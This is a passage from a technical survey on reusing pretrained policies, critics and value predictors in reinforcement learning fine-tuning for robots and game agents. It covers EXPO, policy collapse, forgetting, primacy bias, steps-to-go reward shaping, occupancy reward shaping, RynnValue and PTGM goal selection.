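- training a second, simpler policy to maximise Q while staying close to the pretrained one;
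- adjusting the pretrained policy's actions in the direction that raises Q.

None improved final performance or preference accuracy over ordinary critic pretraining.

Initialization via Policy Ensemble trains several additional policies on the demonstrations, runs each in the environment, and adds the resulting trajectories to the replay buffer before fine-tuning. A single policy's actions cluster tightly in each state, which gives a critic little basis for assigning different values to different actions. Policies trained separately on the same demonstrations produce more varied actions. On average, the method improved fine-tuning performance by a factor of 1.26 over ordinary critic pretraining. Five additional policies worked best when the total number of trajectories was held constant.

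Collecting the extra attempts takes time on a real robot. For the square peg, the researchers collected 200 attempts in addition to 100 demonstrations. Between 10% and 30% of the attempts failed, depending on the task, and these failures may be part of why the extra data helps. The Robomimic demonstrations contain only successes, and *Actionable Models* showed that a Q-function learns little about bad actions from successes alone.

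Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, using a frozen base policy and a learned correction. Adding 20,000 transitions from the base policy to the replay buffer made learning much faster. Without them, the agent failed completely at the hardest task, inserting a peg from the side. Training the critic on those transitions before training the correction did not help further and often made results worse.

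They traced the harm to a bonus for random behaviour, which grows with −ln π(a). The correction starts out almost deterministic, so ln π(a) is very large and the bonus becomes a penalty that far outweighs the task reward. The critic's estimates fell to extreme negative values before the correction had learned anything. Removing the bonus during pretraining prevented this, but the critic then had to switch objectives when fine-tuning began.

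The two studies disagree about whether more varied data helps. Ma and colleagues found that data from the base policy alone worked as well as, or better than, data with added exploration. The policy ensemble also adds variety, but all of its actions come from policies trained to do the task, and such actions may be more informative than exploratory disturbances.

These results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that critics transfer well after training on many skills with varied data, because the July 2026 study pretrained each critic on a single task with at most 100 demonstrations.

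### The policy's prior stays in place

The critic's starting values fade, but EXPO preserves the policy's pretrained behavior through two constraints that don't weaken as training continues. The first is β, which limits how far a correction can move the base policy's action. It was 0.1 in the July 2026 study, so if actions range from −1 to 1, a correction can shift each component by at most a twentieth of the range. The second is that the base policy continues to train by imitation, and half of the data it imitates are the original demonstrations.

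The agent can gradually move further from the demonstrations than the bound allows in one step, because the base policy also imitates the agent's own corrected actions. Suppose the demonstrations always use an action of 0 in some state and the best action is 1. The agent can try 0.1, learn to imitate it, try 0.2, and so on, reaching 1 after at least ten rounds. If half of the base policy's samples still come from the old action, the chance that all eight samples do is only 0.4%, so the agent nearly always has a newer action to choose from. But it will reach 1 only if the critic's value estimate rises with each small step. If only an action of 1 improves the outcome, the agent might never discover it.

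Ma and colleagues' method freezes the base policy, so the bound on how far each action can differ from the base policy's is fixed. With a correction of at most 0.1, the agent can't choose 1 in a state where the base policy chooses 0, whatever the reward. Small corrections can still add up over an episode. If each action moves an arm by up to one centimetre, corrections of a millimetre per step could shift it by three centimetres over 30 steps, as long as the base policy doesn't steer it back.

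The original EXPO experiments give evidence that a policy's prior affects the end result. Dong and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of demonstrations for the square-peg task and measured success after a million online steps. Agents with better demonstrations, judged by how well plain imitation worked, also succeeded more often at the end. With a stronger exploration bonus, however, agents became nearly perfect even when imitation alone succeeded less than 10% of the time. The lasting difference was therefore mostly due to what the agents had tried, which makes the prior an exploration prior in the sense used earlier.

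The demonstrations need not stay in the buffer. On two easier tasks, lifting a block and moving a can, Dong and colleagues replaced them with an equal number of attempts by the pretrained policy and got similar results. The policy had retained enough of the demonstrated behaviour to produce useful data.

A strong policy can make a pretrained critic unnecessary. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applied the algorithm to a large vision-language-action model on real robots. On eight tasks, including flipping an egg and hitting a pool ball into a pocket, the robots succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials after an average of 19.1 minutes of online data. Where the model couldn't do a task at first, the team trained it on demonstrations until it succeeded about 40% of the time. A human operator also took over when the robot went wrong, often at first and eventually not at all. These interventions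 supplied much of the guidance that a good critic would otherwise provide.

If the base policy had learned to reach goals, the same design would preserve its familiar routes. If the fine-tuned agent still preferred those routes, an experimenter would have to attribute at least some of the preference to the bound and the continued imitation. Repeating the test with a larger β and without the old data would show how much of the preference they caused.

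### Removing the constraint can destroy the policy

In *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a constraint hurts performance. They pretrained simulated walking robots with TD3-BC, which is TD3 plus a penalty for departing from the actions in the data. They then trained online for 200,000 steps, with or without the penalty. A third version, TD3-C, limited how far the policy could move from a slowly updated copy of itself.

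The table gives average scores over ten runs before and after online training, for data from a partly trained agent.

| Robot | Penalty kept | Penalty dropped | Limited step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 47 → 49 | 47 → 70 | 47 → 66 |
| Hopper | 55 → 58 | 55 → 89 | 57 → 87 |
| Walker | 81 → 85 | 81 → 82 | 79 → 79 |
| Ant | 111 → 121 | 113 → 123 | 112 → 123 |

For the half-cheetah, keeping the penalty prevented nearly all of the possible improvement. This large effect of the prior came from the penalty rather than the inherited weights, since agents without the penalty started from equivalent weights and moved away from the old behaviour. The penalty depends on actions in the replay buffer, which at first held mostly old data. When Luo and colleagues left the old data out, agents with the penalty improved much more and matched or beat those without it on six of eight datasets.

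On some datasets, dropping the penalty caused what Luo and colleagues call policy collapse, in which performance fell sharply as soon as online training began. The critic overestimated the value of unfamiliar states, and the policy shifted toward those states before experience could correct the estimates. The collapse was worse when the pretraining data were less varied. Most agents recovered within the 200,000 steps, but in a shorter experiment the drop could look like a permanent effect of pretraining.

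A critic can also fail by being too pessimistic. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed all the old data when fine-tuning began. On a kitchen task, agents pretrained with IQL or CQL, another offline method, fell to almost 0% success and never recovered. CQL is designed to assign low values to unfamiliar actions. When the agent's first online steps lead somewhere unfamiliar, the Bellman update copies those low values back to the actions that led there. If the next state is worth 0.8 but the critic estimates it at 0.1, a good action that leads there also ends up with a value of about 0.1, and the agent abandons it.

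Zhou and colleagues prevented this by letting the frozen pretrained policy act for the first 5,000 steps and training on the data it collected. They then used an ordinary online algorithm without any penalty. When a real robot was trained to insert a peg, its successes rose from 13 to 20 out of 20 trials in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes spent collecting the initial data.

In their experiments, a pretrained Q-function sped up learning in the ant mazes but brought no additional benefit in some other domains. They attribute this difference to the wider coverage of the maze data. The design also differs from that of the July 2026 study. Zhou and colleagues' agents no longer had the old data, so the pretrained networks were their only source of the information in it. Both results concern learning speed, and neither implies a lasting preference for particular states.

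### Forgetting what the agent stops visiting

Fine-tuning changes behaviour most unpredictably in states the agent doesn't visit, because updates from the states it does visit change weights that both depend on. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. Their robot arm had to complete four stages in order: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling out a peg, and pushing an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do the last two stages but not the first two.

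While the agent learned to hammer, it forgot the later stages and had to relearn them when it reached them. Its learning curve was almost identical to that of an agent trained from scratch. With a KL penalty on stored states from pretraining, the agent completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

They also checked whether the agent recovered its original solution to the wall task. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate was zero, although it still gave some of the original actions a high probability. It later relearned the task with a different solution, and the original actions remained less likely than before fine-tuning. This is unusually direct evidence that an agent can lose a pretrained skill even when the final task requires it.

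Agents can also forget behaviour whose benefits come later. In the dungeon game NetHack, solving a set of box-pushing puzzles brings no immediate reward but gives access to valuable equipment. Ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse at the puzzles, while adding a penalty computed on stored expert states preserved the skill. Designers therefore can't rely on pretraining alone to preserve such skills.

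Forgetting during fine-tuning can be mistaken for a lasting bias from pretraining. Suppose an agent learned to reach both near and distant rooms during goal-reaching pretraining, then was fine-tuned only in the near ones. It may forget how to reach the distant rooms and so choose the near ones whenever rewards are equal. This would look like a preference for familiar states inherited from pretraining, even though fine-tuning caused it. Measuring how reliably the agent reaches each room before and after fine-tuning would distinguish the two explanations.

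### Early training that later data cannot correct

Networks can also have the opposite problem and fail to learn from new experience because of what they learned first. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) collected 100 data points from a four-legged robot learning to run and updated the agent 100,000 times on them. They then resumed normal training, but the agent hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions.

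In a second experiment, updating an agent nine times per step also made it perform poorly. A new agent with random weights learned quickly when given the first agent's replay buffer, so the data had been good enough and the problem was in the first agent's networks. Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the buffer raised a standard algorithm's average score across a set of control tasks from 501 to 656, though the confidence intervals overlap.

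The same thing could happen in pretraining. Two of the three failed repairs in the July 2026 study used 100,000 offline updates, on as few as ten demonstrations for some tasks. Ten demonstrations contain more than 100 data points, and the critics had safeguards against overfitting, but the study didn't rule out overfitting as a cause. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later research has moved from early overfitting toward causes that can be measured inside the network, such as units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and features that collapse into fewer dimensions.

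Damage of this kind could leave a pretrained agent permanently below a from-scratch baseline even if the agent has no preference for reachable states. A control based on Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment would train a new network on the pretrained agent's replay buffer. If the new network learns to collect the distant reward that the original agent passes up, the original agent's problem was probably a failure to learn.

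## Predicted steps to the goal as a reward

The pretrained critics in the last section lost influence as the agent's own returns replaced their estimates. A pretrained value that supplies the reward is never corrected this way, because the agent treats the reward as given. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward to train robots. A network predicts how many steps remain until the goal, and the robot earns reward when the prediction falls.

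### Learning to count down

Training starts from PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that was trained on web images and text but no robot data. The first stage is supervised training on recorded episodes. Given camera images and a goal, usually a written instruction, the network learns to imitate the recorded action and to predict how many steps later the recording reached the goal. For the current observation o and goal g, it outputs a probability for each number of steps, and d(o,g) is the mean number of steps.

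The predictions can be quite detailed. In one simulated episode, a two-armed robot was about to push a peg into a socket, and the network predicted success within a few steps. The gripper then let go too early, and in the next frame the prediction had several peaks, ranging from a quick recovery to a slow one.

In the second stage, the robot practises online. Its reward for a step is

r = d(o_t,g) − d(o_t+1,g)

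If the predicted number of steps falls from 12 to 10, the robot receives a reward of 2. If it drops the object and the prediction rises from 12 to 40, the reward is −28. A frozen copy of the first-stage network computes these predictions, while the policy starts from a separate first-stage copy and keeps changing.

The frozen copy also detects success. An episode ends as soon as d(o,g) is at or below a very small threshold, because otherwise much of the data would show the robot idle after finishing the task. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this threshold more reliable than training the network to classify success directly. Episodes also end at a time limit or when a human operator stops them. In the peg task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a small reward for meeting the success condition.

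The learning algorithm is REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0.9, which adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. After every 16 updates, the robot discards its data and collects more with the new policy. The algorithm has no critic, so the pretrained predictor affects learning only by determining the reward and when the episode ends.

### What practice added

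Most of the experiments used LanguageTable, where a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a board. The simulated dataset contains 181,020 human-controlled episodes. The robots practised only instructions to move one block to another. The table gives approximate success rates before and after practice, and expresses extra episodes as a share of the episodes with such instructions in the full dataset.

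| Setting | Amount of practice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks, 10% of the dataset | 1% extra episodes | 45% | 75% |
| Real blocks, 20% or 80% of the dataset | 3% extra episodes, about 20 hours | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Trained on real blocks, practised in simulation | 3% extra episodes | 22% | 59% |
| Real banana in place of the blocks | 8 hours on two robots | 63% | 85% |

In the first setting, the extra 1% is roughly 850 episodes. Imitating eight times as much data instead raised success only from 45% to 60%. One person could supervise three or four real robots at once, resetting a station when a block fell off or nobody had shuffled the blocks for a few minutes. On the simulated peg task, 5,000 recorded episodes plus 2,500 practice episodes gave better results than imitating 10,000 episodes and about the same results as imitating 15,000.

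The main ablation varied the starting weights of the step predictor that supplies the reward. All policies started from PaLI, but the predictor started from PaLI, from a version whose vision and language parts had never been trained together, or from random weights. The PaLI predictor was best at every dataset size, and with 20% of the data it led to better policies than the second predictor did with 80%. The predictor with random weights gave hardly any improvement when data were scarce. The quality of the reward therefore depends heavily on what the predictor learned before it was trained on robot data.

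The banana task is the least like the data, which contain no bananas and no boards without blocks, although the robot started with a policy from earlier practice on blocks. A banana pushed in the wrong place spins instead of moving, and with practice the robot learned to push it at the middle or the tips. The robot therefore learned behaviour absent from the recordings, even if the reward favours familiar states.

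These experiments provide little evidence about lasting bias, and the reward's formula is more informative. Ghasemipour and colleagues report success rates but not which states the robots visited. They also have no from-scratch baseline for the policy, because policies that started from the other two networks imitated too poorly to be worth improving.

### The charge that remains after shaping

Let the potential be Φ = −d, so that states closer to the goal have a higher potential. Potential-based shaping would then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = d(s,g) − γd(s′,g) for each step from s to s′. The reward that the robots received has no γ, and the difference is easy to isolate:

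d(s,g) − d(s′,g) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The term in square brackets cancels over an episode that ends at the goal, so by the shaping theorem it doesn't affect which policy is best. The second term is a penalty of (1 − γ)d(s′,g) at every step. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 2 for entering a state from which the network predicts 20 more steps.

Summing over an episode that reaches the goal shows what the agent is maximising:

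return from s0 = d(s0,g) − (1 − γ)[d(s1,g) + γd(s2,g) + γ²d(s3,g) + …]

The agent can't change d(s0,g), so only the penalties affect how it ranks routes. Without them, every successful route would have the same return, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a faster one.

If d were the temporal distance and outcomes were certain, the penalties would do no harm, since the shortest route has the lowest possible d at every step. But the network learned d from recordings, so d reflects how long the policy that produced the data took to reach the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues give the same decomposition. They write μ for this policy and V^μ for its undiscounted value when every step before the goal gives a reward of −1, so V^μ = −d. They call (1 − γ)V^μ(o_t+1,g) the "core reward" and the rest "reward shaping".

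They claim that training is "implicitly regularized" to keep the robot near regions of the state space where μ is proficient, while it becomes more efficient than μ. They consider this an advantage and say the mechanism differs from a KL penalty. They argue this from the equation alone, as they ran no experiment that removed or changed the core reward.

### Two routes of equal length

To see how strong the pull could be, suppose two routes lead from a fork to the same goal, each in ten steps. The policy that collected the data took the first route without wasted steps, so the network correctly predicts 9 steps remaining after the first step, then 8, and so on. On the second route, that policy took three times as many steps as necessary, so the network predicts 27 after the first step, then 24, and so on. At the fork, it predicts 10. The agent has since learned to follow both routes in ten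 steps.

The two routes would tie if each step gave a reward of −1, with or without proper potential-based shaping. With the steps-to-go reward, the familiar route gives 1 at every step, while the unfamiliar route starts with a reward of −17 and then gives 3 at every step.

| γ | Return, familiar route | Return, unfamiliar route | Extra reward at the end of the unfamiliar route needed for a tie | Longest familiar route the agent would still prefer |
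|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.51 | −0.46 | 18 | 19 steps |
| 0.99 | 9.56 | 8.69 | 0.96 | 17 steps |

At γ = 0.9, the agent prefers a familiar route of 19 steps to an unfamiliar one of 10. Raising γ to 0.99 means a much smaller additional task reward can overcome this preference, but it hardly changes how long a detour the agent accepts, because the penalties for both routes shrink together.

Standing still at the fork earns zero, which is better than a negative return. If an obstacle blocked the familiar route but the network still predicted 10 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 would earn a higher return by staying at the fork than by taking the open route to the goal.

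More practice wouldn't remove this preference, because the predictor stays frozen. The preference is a valuation prior in the earlier sense, and it would pass the price test as long as the same reward stayed in use. If the agent had stayed as clumsy on the second route as the policy that produced the data, the higher penalties would have been accurate. Retraining the predictor on the agent's own episodes would let the penalties fall as the agent improved, and Ghasemipour and colleagues mention an earlier method that alternates between training the predictor and training the agent.

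However, the equality between V^μ and −d holds only if the data's policy always reaches the goal eventually. The network learns only from recordings in which the goal occurred, so d measures how fast the policy was when it succeeded and ignores how often it failed. In the ledge example, where a jump works one time in ten, the network would predict one step to the goal from the jumping spot and five from the foot of the safe staircase, so the reward would favour the jumping spot.

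The prediction is also untrained on states missing from the data, so it may be too low there as easily as too high. A prediction that is too low would attract the agent to those states. The recordings for the peg task contained only successes, and Ghasemipour and colleagues list failure states outside the data as an open problem for their reward.

In one of their smaller experiments, a simulated point had to move to a target, and the recordings always took it through five waypoints first. The imitating policy copied these detours, but practice quickly made its paths almost straight. This shows that an agent can unlearn the data policy's habits under this reward. The result isn't evidence against a lasting pull, though, because the detours probably made the data policy slow everywhere, leaving no region where it was especially competent.

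Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that training past the point of best performance could lower success rates, which is consistent with a mismatch between the reward and the task. They describe the drop as over-optimisation of the shaped reward but don't know its cause. The leftover penalty may be responsible, but so may errors in the predictions.

### A reward from where the data's policy went next

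Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, replace the single number of steps with a distribution over future states. Their offline method, ORS, trains a generative model to answer where the data's policy tended to be after taking action a in state s, with sooner states weighted more heavily. The reward is then

r(s,a,g) = − the average of ‖s⁺ − g‖²

where s⁺ is a future state from this distribution and ‖s⁺ − g‖ its straight-line distance from the goal. In practice a second network learns an approximation that is cheaper to compute.

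This reward depends explicitly on how the old policy behaved. Venugopal and colleagues describe two states that are both five steps from the goal. The reward is higher in the state from which the policy that collected the data less often ended up far away. Unlike the steps-to-go reward, ORS has no term that cancels over an episode, so the agent receives the full penalty at every step.

They nevertheless prove that the best policy for this reward is the shortest-path policy. The proof isn't potential-based and needs conditions on both the world and the data:

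- actions have certain outcomes, and from every state some action leads one step closer to the goal;
- a state that is more steps from the goal is also further away in a straight line;
- if one state is a step closer to the goal than another, the data's policy doesn't reverse their order with its next move.

Under these conditions, the reward increases with every step toward the goal. Each such step earns a higher reward immediately and leads to states that earn higher rewards later, so no detour can increase the total reward.

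The second condition fails in any maze where a wall separates the goal from a nearby spot, and much of the method's appeal comes from its results in mazes. The first fails in the fusion-reactor tasks described below, whose dynamics the paper calls stochastic. Even where all the conditions hold, the theorem does not rule out a reachability prior. It guarantees that the agent takes a shortest path, but if several paths are equally short, the reward can still favour the one where the data's policy made better progress. In an experiment with two equally short routes, the agent would systematically prefer one, with no loss in task performance.

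Venugopal and colleagues compared methods on 13 *OGBench* datasets. Their main motivation was that a reward given only at the goal provides a very weak signal far from the goal. At γ = 0.99 and 500 steps away, the value is about 0.007, and a step in the right direction changes it by less than 0.0001, so small errors can easily reverse the order of neighbouring states. When small errors were simulated on recorded expert routes through a large maze, such reversals were about ten times rarer with the ORS reward.

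ORS averaged 44% success, compared with 20% for the same learning algorithm with a sparse reward. In the largest maze, it raised success from 0% to 56%, although a method that plans with subgoals reached 72%. A reward based only on the current state's straight-line distance to the goal gave 3% there. The ORS reward is evidently useful because it contains information about where the policy that collected the data went, but this information also causes the bias.

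The closest competitor, at 36%, comes from *Learning Goal-Conditioned Policies Offline with Self-Supervised Reward Shaping* (Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023), which uses a reward of −d(s′,g) at every step. Apart from a constant factor, this is the leftover charge by itself, and for the same d it would rank successful routes exactly as the steps-to-go reward does. But Mezghani and colleagues compute d differently. They select well-separated states from the data, connect two of them if a recorded step leads from the neighbourhood of one to that of the other, and measure the shortest path through the resulting graph. A short route gets a low charge even if no recorded episode followed it from end to end, so the data policy's slowness matters less than in the two-route example. Coverage still matters, since the graph has no proper links through regions that the data never crossed.

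Such a graph also assumes that the agent can repeat any recorded step at will, which is the error behind the teleporter example. Venugopal and colleagues suspect this assumption is why the graph method did poorly on three control tasks for the DIII-D fusion reactor. ORS had the best average score on two of the tasks and came close to the best on the third, though the error ranges overlapped in several comparisons.

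All of these tasks still consist of reaching goals, and the results are success rates or tracking scores after training. They show that a reward tied to old behaviour can help a lot offline, where the agent would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from, but they don't measure what an agent would give up to stay in states that the data covers well.

### Restoring the discount factor

RynnValue, a model from Alibaba's research academy, uses predicted time in the form that the theorem covers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained it on more than 7,000 hours of robot recordings, simulations and first-person videos of people. From a written instruction and a series of images, it predicts v, the number of seconds until the task is complete. The labels come from timestamps, once the researchers have fixed the moment of completion in each clip. For reinforcement learning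 they set Φ = −v and use the reward

κ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 1 for each step, without the −1 on the step that completes the task

with κ = 0.1. The constant κ only rescales the potential. In the two-route example, the predictions would cancel and the cost of 1 per step would decide, so the routes would tie as they should. This holds even if the predictions are badly wrong.

The guarantee still depends on how episodes end. When an episode ends in success, v should be close to zero. An episode can also end in failure or after 600 low-level control steps, and the published formula doesn't set the potential to zero in those cases. If the model predicts 30 more seconds when the episode ends, a penalty of 3 remains, discounted over the length of the episode. The potential therefore shouldn't change the optimal policy when attempts succeed, but it can influence a choice between routes with different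 risks of failure.

Huang and colleagues tested the reward on four tasks with a two-armed robot, such as moving a steak from a pan to a plate with a spatula. None of the tasks was in the model's training data. The comparison includes Robometer, a reward model trained partly on human-labelled comparisons between attempts. Its reward is applied through the same shaping formula, with κ = 1. The table gives average success over 20 trials per task.

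| Reward | Learning offline | Learning online |
|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| With potential from Robometer | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| With potential from RynnValue | 82.5% | 72.5% |

Imitation alone reached 23.8%. The two columns aren't comparable, because the online tests varied the starting positions on three tasks, and on two tasks the online agents began from a policy already trained offline with Robometer's potential.

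Apart from failed endings, all three rewards have the same best policy, so the large gaps between them come from finite training. Müller and Kudenko found the same kind of effect when they shifted a potential by just a constant.

### When the countdown ignores what happens

A model can predict remaining time accurately on its training data without using what the images show. If its input is always eight evenly spaced images of a successful episode, it can learn to predict three remaining intervals at the fifth image. Huang and colleagues call such rules shortcuts and identify three of them, which are relying on regular intervals between images, relying on the order of the images, and extrapolating from the predictions for earlier images. A model that uses these shortcuts predicts a smooth countdown even while the robot drops the bread. Its predictions would be useless as a steps-to-go reward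 because the robot would receive the same reward for every step, whatever it did.

They countered the first two by sampling images at irregular times and shuffling them, and the third by preventing the parts of the network that make one prediction from using information from those that make another. They then had the model rank attempts at a task from failed to successful and compared its order with human judgments, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The full model scored 0.70, compared with 0.66 for Robometer. The score fell to 0.16 without shuffling and to 0.21 with evenly spaced images. Removing the restriction between predictions during training lowered it only to 0.61.

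The ranking uses only the prediction for an attempt's last image, whereas a reward requires every prediction along the way to be right. This may explain why the ranking improved from 0.65 to 0.70 when later predictions could use earlier ones at inference, even though the model was trained without that access. Huang and colleagues point out that the improvement doesn't establish that individual predictions became more accurate or more sensitive to setbacks.

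The predictor of Ghasemipour and colleagues could hardly learn the same shortcuts, because on LanguageTable it receives only the current and previous images and has to estimate the remaining time from the scene. Its estimates can still be wrong when the images don't show what matters, a problem RynnValue also had. Placing a box in a drawer requires a stable grip and exact alignment, which the outside cameras hardly show. Online learning improved success on this task only from 50% to 70%.

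Errors of this kind do more damage when v is used directly to select data or actions than when it is used for shaping. Huang and colleagues also used RynnValue to discard weak segments from the demonstrations before imitation. Average success over the four tasks rose from 35% to 42.5%, but success on the drawer task fell from 40% to zero, probably because the filter removed useful segments that looked like poor ones. In another test, a frozen policy proposed four short action sequences at a time, each with a forecast of its outcome, and the robot carried out the one for which RynnValue predicted the most progress. Success on two tasks rose from 67.5% to 80%, a gain of five successes in 40 trials. Errors in v don't cancel out in this kind of selection as they do in shaping, so if RynnValue consistently underrates unfamiliar situations, the robot will avoid them for as long as the model makes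 the selection.

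## Learning to choose goals for a frozen policy

A pretrained goal-conditioned policy can perform a new task without further training if a second policy learns from the task's reward which goals to give it. *Pre-Training Goal-Based Models for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method, called PTGM, to the video game Minecraft and a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Freezing the pretrained policy prevents training on the new task from overwriting its skills, but also from correcting its weaknesses.

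### How PTGM works

For Minecraft, pretraining uses 39 million frames of people playing, labelled with their key presses and mouse movements. Yuan and colleagues take a stretch of k steps, relabel it with its outcome as the goal g, and train the policy P to imitate the player's action in each state s:

loss = average of −ln P(a|s,g)

The value of k varies between 15 and 200, so the policy learns to pursue both near and distant goals. There is no value function, and the policy inherits the players' habits, an effect Eysenbach and colleagues showed for imitation of relabeled data. A Minecraft goal is a 16-frame video clip, so it can show an activity, such as attacking a sheep, as well as a place. A pretrained network called MineCLIP condenses the clip into 512 numbers.

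Learning to output 512 numbers by trial and error would be very hard, so PTGM reduces the choice to a short list. Yuan and colleagues sample many goals from the data, place similar ones near each other on a two-dimensional map, divide the map into clusters, and keep the goal at the centre of each, which leaves 100 goals in Minecraft and 50 in the kitchen. The high-level policy picks one of these goals, the frozen policy pursues it for 100 steps in Minecraft or 20 in the kitchen, and then the high-level policy picks again.

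A third network, the goal prior p, learns from the same recordings which cluster a player in a given state is likely to reach next. The high-level policy π then maximises the average of

Σ over choices t of γ^t · [ R_t − α · KL( p(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t) ) ]

where R_t is the reward collected while the t-th goal is in force.

This KL penalty takes its two distributions in the opposite order from the penalty discussed earlier. The agent loses reward for neglecting goals that are likely under the prior, so it always gives them some probability. A large enough reward still overrides the prior. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two goals with α = 0.05, PTGM's setting in Minecraft, and the prior gives the better goal a probability of only 1%. If that goal earns 1 more unit of reward than the other, the policy that maximises the penalised reward picks it 95% of the time. If it earns 10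 more, the policy picks it 99.5% of the time.

### Results and ablations

In the kitchen, the agent has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light, and no recording contains all four. PTGM usually completed three. SPiRL, an older method that picks learned skills instead of goals, did about as well but needed more experience, and fine-tuning an imitation policy did much worse.

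The five Minecraft tasks were chopping a log, filling a bucket with water, mining cobblestone, mining iron ore and fighting a spider. The agent received a reward of 1 for success, plus a reward from MineCLIP for how well recent frames matched a description of the task. After a million steps, PTGM was the only method with good success rates on all five, although its rate for iron ore stayed below 40%. STEVE-1, which follows written instructions, was good at chopping logs but did poorly on the other four. Since STEVE-1 uses the same kind of low-level policy, PTGM's advantage on those four must come mainly from learning which goals to choose.

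Fine-tuning VPT, a large imitation policy for Minecraft, failed on the cobblestone and iron ore tasks. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the policy quickly lost the skill of hitting the same block until it broke. Reinforcement learning from scratch had failed on all of these tasks in earlier work, so it can't serve as a baseline for testing whether pretraining leaves a lasting bias.

Without the goal prior, results for logs and iron ore varied much more from run to run, probably because the agent explored the 100 goals at random. On the log task, penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.05 worked best. A weight of 0.5 slowed learning, perhaps because the agent learned to match the prior more than to do the task.

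The goal prior was less useful as a starting point. In Minecraft, PTGM's high-level policy initially picks every goal equally often. When Yuan and colleagues initialised it with the prior instead, it did better at chopping logs but worse on the three other tasks they tested. Tree-chopping is the most common behaviour in the recordings, so this agent rarely tried the goals that the other tasks required. Few studies of reuse measure this pull toward familiar behaviour. The pull seems to act through exploration, and training for longer than a million steps might have removed it.

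The agent learned to chop trees with 100, 500 or 5,000 goals, though somewhat more slowly with 5,000. With 10 goals it didn't improve, because none of the 10 cluster centres showed tree-chopping. It still succeeded occasionally, since goals that showed players hitting other blocks sometimes made the frozen policy hit a tree. Without clustering, the agent failed in both Minecraft and the kitchen, where a goal has only 21 numbers. Most of the goal vectors it produced in the kitchen didn't correspond to any real arrangement of the arm and objects, and the frozen policy responded badly to them.

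### The limit of a frozen policy

As the run with 10 goals illustrates, a task reward can change which goals the high-level policy picks, but not how the frozen policy acts on them. If no sequence of goals makes the frozen policy chop a tree, the agent won't learn to do it, however large the reward for a log. Adding goals solved the problem here because the frozen policy could already chop trees. It wouldn't help with a skill the policy never learned. Yuan and colleagues give the example of milking a cow, which hardly appears in the recordings.

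More often, the frozen policy can do a task, but badly. Suppose breaking a block takes ten hits in a row, and under the best available goal the policy hits with probability 0.9 at each step, so it breaks the block in 35% of attempts. A larger reward makes the agent try more often, but the success rate stays at 35%. If the weights could change, training on the same reward would raise the hit probability toward 1.

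This affects the price test. Suppose the frozen policy reaches a familiar chest in 90% of attempts and an equally distant, unfamiliar one in 30%. The agent should switch to the unfamiliar chest only when its reward is more than three times as large. This preference for the familiar chest reflects a competence prior rather than a valuation prior, because the high-level policy has estimated both chances correctly. An agent trained from scratch could learn to reach both chests equally well, and would then switch as soon as the unfamiliar one held the larger reward. The competence prior, and therefore the difference between the two agents, lasts as long as the policy stays frozen. If the frozen policy can never reach the unfamiliar chest, no reward is large enough to make the agent switch.

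An agent may therefore pass up a large reward for different reasons. If the cause is a KL penalty, raising the reward is enough. If it is an exploration prior, the experimenter can force the agent to collect the reward a few times. Neither fix works if the frozen policy can't collect the reward. In that case, the policy needs further training, or the agent needs access to goals outside its current list. The same limit applies to a planner that chooses subgoals for a frozen policy.

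Poor results with a frozen policy can also come from a poor choice of goal. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested this on policies that take a vector z as input, among them HILP and forward-backward representations. The usual regression for choosing z ignores any part of the reward that the pretrained features can't express. They kept the policy frozen and searched for a better z through trial and error in the environment. Performance improved by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes, so the frozen policies were already capable of better behaviour than they showed with the z chosen by regression. Poorly chosen goals may also partly explain the low scores of Kim and colleagues' frozen skills. Measuring how much freezing limits performance would require searching the goals thoroughly and comparing the best result with that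 of an unfrozen agent.

### A bound on what goals can cost

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derived an upper bound on the return an agent loses by acting only through goals. In their setting, a high-level policy picks a goal every c steps, and a mapping Ψ turns the current state and the goal into a behaviour for those c steps. They compare the best policy of this kind with the best policy that can choose any c-step behaviour at all. The loss is the largest difference between the two values over all states:

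SubOpt(Ψ) = max over s of [ V*(s) − V_Ψ(s) ]

If rewards depend only on the state and never exceed R_max in size, their Theorem 3 gives SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ C · ε. After adding up the weights in their formula, the constant is

C = 2γ · R_max / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ^c) ]

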